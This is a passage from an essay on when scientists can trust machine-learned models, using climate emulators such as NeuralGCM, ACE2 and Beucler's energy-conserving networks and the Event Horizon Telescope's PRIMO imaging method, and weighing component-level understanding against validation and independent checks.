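Keeping some of the physics in a learned model helps, but the model can still fail. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, solves the equations of motion for large-scale winds in the conventional way and uses a neural network for everything else. The researchers ran 37 simulations with observed sea temperatures, and 22 stayed stable for the full 40 years. When they made the sea 1 or 2 K warmer, the atmosphere responded much as it does in physics-based models. At 4 K, the response was not what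 they expected.

In 2024 Spencer Clark and colleagues connected ACE2, the Allen Institute's learned model of the atmosphere, to a simple ocean and trained it on physics-based simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. In each simulation the climate had already settled. The network then reproduced the settled climate for tripled carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data, including the patterns of warming and the change in heavy rain.

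The model had more trouble with climates that were still changing. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, the surface warmed realistically but the stratosphere changed in sudden jumps. When the researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide all at once, the simulated atmosphere switched far too quickly to the state expected at that level, whereas in the real world the ocean would delay most of the warming for decades. The model also failed to conserve energy in this test.

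The network failed in this way because it was trained on settled climates, where high carbon dioxide always comes with a warm sea, so it had no examples from which to learn their separate effects. A physics-based model has separate equations for how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation and how the sea heats the air. The test with tripled carbon dioxide could not reveal the problem because the sea had already warmed in that test too.

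The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) applies the design of AMIP, an early comparison of atmosphere models, to learned and hybrid models. Participants train their models on data that end in 2014, then simulate the climate since 1979 using observed sea temperatures. The protocol also includes runs in which the sea is 2 or 4 K warmer. These runs can show how widely the models disagree about a warmer world, but not which model is right, because there are no observations to check them against.

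### Three kinds of understanding

Many of these failures became apparent only after someone thought to test for them. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that scientists should therefore know more about a learned model than its scores. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs on a test, as with the scores for AIFS.
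- Statistical understanding is knowing how outputs depend on inputs, for example that a network predicts temperatures near the ground mainly from temperatures higher up.
- Component-level understanding is being able to identify the part of a model that makes it succeed or fail.

Researchers often seek statistical understanding with programs that highlight the inputs that seem to matter most. But different programs can give conflicting results for the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed people who use such programs, and 84% said they had seen such conflicts. O'Loughlin and colleagues add that even when scientists correctly identify which inputs matter, they still don't know how the network combines them.

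Their main example of component-level understanding comes from Tom Beucler and colleagues, who trained three networks to replace the cloud and radiation formulas of a climate model. One had no constraints. In another, the training penalised violations of conservation laws. In the third, fixed final layers calculated some of the outputs from the others so that energy, water and radiation always balanced. The table shows the mean squared imbalance for two of them, in the training climate and in one 4 K warmer:

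| Network | Training climate (W²/m⁴) | 4 K warmer (W²/m⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 458 | 300,000 |
| Fixed final layers | 0.0000000007 | 0.000000002 |

The square roots give a typical imbalance for the unconstrained network of about 21 watts per square metre in the training climate and about 550 in the warmer one, which is more than the average sunlight reaching the Earth. With the fixed layers, only rounding errors remained.

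The unconstrained network nevertheless made the most accurate predictions in the training climate. Both constrained networks did better in the warmer climate, so a developer who relied on accuracy in the training climate would have chosen the wrong network for the warmer one.

Forecasts from an earlier version of FourCastNet, for example, became unstable within ten days. Its developers traced the problem to a layer that broke weather patterns down into sine and cosine waves. These suit a flat map whose opposite edges join, as if the North Pole were next to the South Pole. The forecast scores had shown that something was wrong, but fixing it required knowing how this layer worked. Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced the waves with ones suited to a sphere, and the network then stayed stable for up to a year.

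### Whether trust requires component-level understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues regard component-level understanding as a stronger basis for trust than the other two kinds. In *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) adds that it lets scientists answer more what-if questions. For instance, they can ask whether an instability would persist if they changed one layer, then design an experiment to find out. Answering such questions helps them explain to decision-makers when a model deserves trust.

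Beucler's networks do not fit this view well. The network with only a penalty during training also did well in the warmer climate, although it has no component to which anyone can attribute its success. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge this, but compare the network to a climate model whose output is corrected after it runs. They think it is better to know that a model gives a physically consistent answer for physical reasons.

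The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the penalty influenced what the network learned rather than correcting its output. But scientists can know before a test that the fixed layers will enforce conservation, even for inputs nobody has tried, and the penalty offers no such guarantee outside the training data.

Understanding a model's components therefore does not seem necessary for trust in general. Forecasters can reasonably rely on AIFS for next week's temperature because they have thousands of recent cases to judge it by, even though few forecasters could say what any of its layers does. Component-level understanding is clearly useful for repair, as with FourCastNet. It matters most for trust when scientists cannot test a model in the conditions they care about, because they then need some reason to expect its past success to continue. A conserved quantity can be part of that reason,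 and so can a successful test in a simulated warmer climate, if the simulation is sound.

### Guidance on verification and validation

Jakeman and colleagues, who adapt engineering standards to learned models, include an explanation of how the model makes its predictions as only one of 16 recommendations. The table condenses them:

| Stage | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | State the model's purpose and what scientists already know; specify the conditions for each test and for later use; choose the outputs that matter; justify the type of model |
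| Verification | Test the code on simple invented problems; test accuracy on realistic ones |
| Validation | Fit uncertain inputs to observations, with probabilities; test the model on unused data against the needs of its purpose; estimate every source of uncertainty |
| Throughout | Document the data, how developers processed them and how they chose settings; measure sensitivity to random choices in training; test the software and make results reproducible; compare the model with alternatives; explain its predictions |

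The usual convergence test does not work for most networks, so the guidance proposes a substitute that resembles a manufactured solution. A tester gives a network random parameters, uses it to generate artificial data, and checks whether training on that data recovers the same parameters or predictions. The tester should then repeat this with more data and different random starts, and report how the error changes.

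Developers often say they have validated a network when they have only tested it on held-back data, a confusion that the recommendations on validation address. In the Humboldt Glacier example, researchers train a network on output from a simplified physical simulation to calculate the ice's speed from its thickness and the friction beneath it. Testing the network on held-back output shows how well it imitates the simulation, but only the later comparison with the real grounding line shows whether the results fit the glacier.

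In 2025, Björn Lütjens and colleagues tested a simple formula on a standard benchmark for neural networks that predict regional climate under different emissions. The formula, which multiplies global warming by a fixed factor for each place, beat a network with about 100 million parameters on three of the four variables.

The recommendations are sensible, but following them does not show whether a model is good enough. Jakeman and colleagues say the model's users must set that threshold. They also concede that researchers still lack reliable ways to estimate how wrong a purely learned model may be outside the conditions in which it was tested.

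### Opaque methods in black-hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that scientists can trust an opaque method without explaining it if other methods can check it. Their case is the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together work like a single telescope nearly as large as the Earth. The telescopes cover only a small part of that area, so many different images fit the data, and imaging programs have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Learned methods could speed up this work, which is slow. The collaboration published its first image in 2019 from observations made in 2017, and did not publish one from its 2018 observations until 2024.

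In a search for asteroids, researchers could rely on a classifier without knowing how it reached its decisions because experts checked its results. Over 11,000 volunteers had looked for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and researchers used their results to train the classifier. It found 2,487 further candidates, of which experts confirmed 1,701. Almost a third failed the check, so the classifier would not have been reliable without the experts.

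Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Scientists keep track of biases that the method may introduce.
3. Scientists first test the method where they already know the answers from other sources.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of a familiar object at a familiar resolution. Results for anything new must also meet the fourth.

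A network that predicts the amount of matter in the universe shows how the first condition can fail. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained it on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the amount to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another. It had apparently learned something specific to the simulations it was trained on, and it was hard to find out what because the network was opaque.

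The same danger exists in simulations of black holes. Astronomers simulate the hot, magnetised gas around them with programs that combine fluid physics with general relativity. In 2022 the collaboration compared many such simulations with Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using eleven observational constraints. Five used the telescope's data on the source's size and shape, four used other observations, and two concerned how the source varies with time.

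None of the standard simulations met all eleven constraints. With the two constraints on variability set aside, two models passed the other nine in every version of the calculation. Six models with less usual assumptions seemed to pass everything at first, but each failed at least one constraint when the astronomers ran it for longer. They could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a constraint was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Lenhard and Winsberg described the same difficulty with tracing errors in climate models, and here it occurs in a conventional simulation, before any machine learning.

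A learned method trained on these simulations can inherit their faults. Doboszewski and Elder's main example is PRIMO, which learns common patterns from 30,720 simulated images and uses them to fill gaps in the telescope's data. In 2023 researchers used it to make an image of another black hole, M87*, about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a neural network, and its workings are fairly easy to follow, so the worry about trusting it comes almost entirely from the simulations.

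For M87* the inherited fault may not matter much, because a clear group of simulations reproduces what astronomers observe there. When researchers trained the method on random blobs instead of simulated black holes, it could still reconstruct the images, though it needed more patterns. In Parker's terms, the same training set may be adequate for M87* but not for Sagittarius A*, where it could mislead astronomers because none of the simulations is quite right.

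Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the extra sharpness even for M87*. Details finer than the telescope can resolve come from the simulations, and no other method can yet check them. PRIMO also used an estimate of the black hole's mass that relied partly on the 2019 image, so its agreement with that image is not fully independent evidence.

Their conditions suit forecasts better than climate projections. Weather centres can check AIFS against stations, balloons and a physics-based model every day. Nobody has observed a world 4 K warmer, so a learned climate model cannot meet the third condition for it. The independent methods required by the fourth would be other simulations, many with similar weaknesses in how they represent clouds. O'Loughlin's demand for knowledge of components matters most for these projections, and it applies as much to the simulations that supply the training data as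 to the network.
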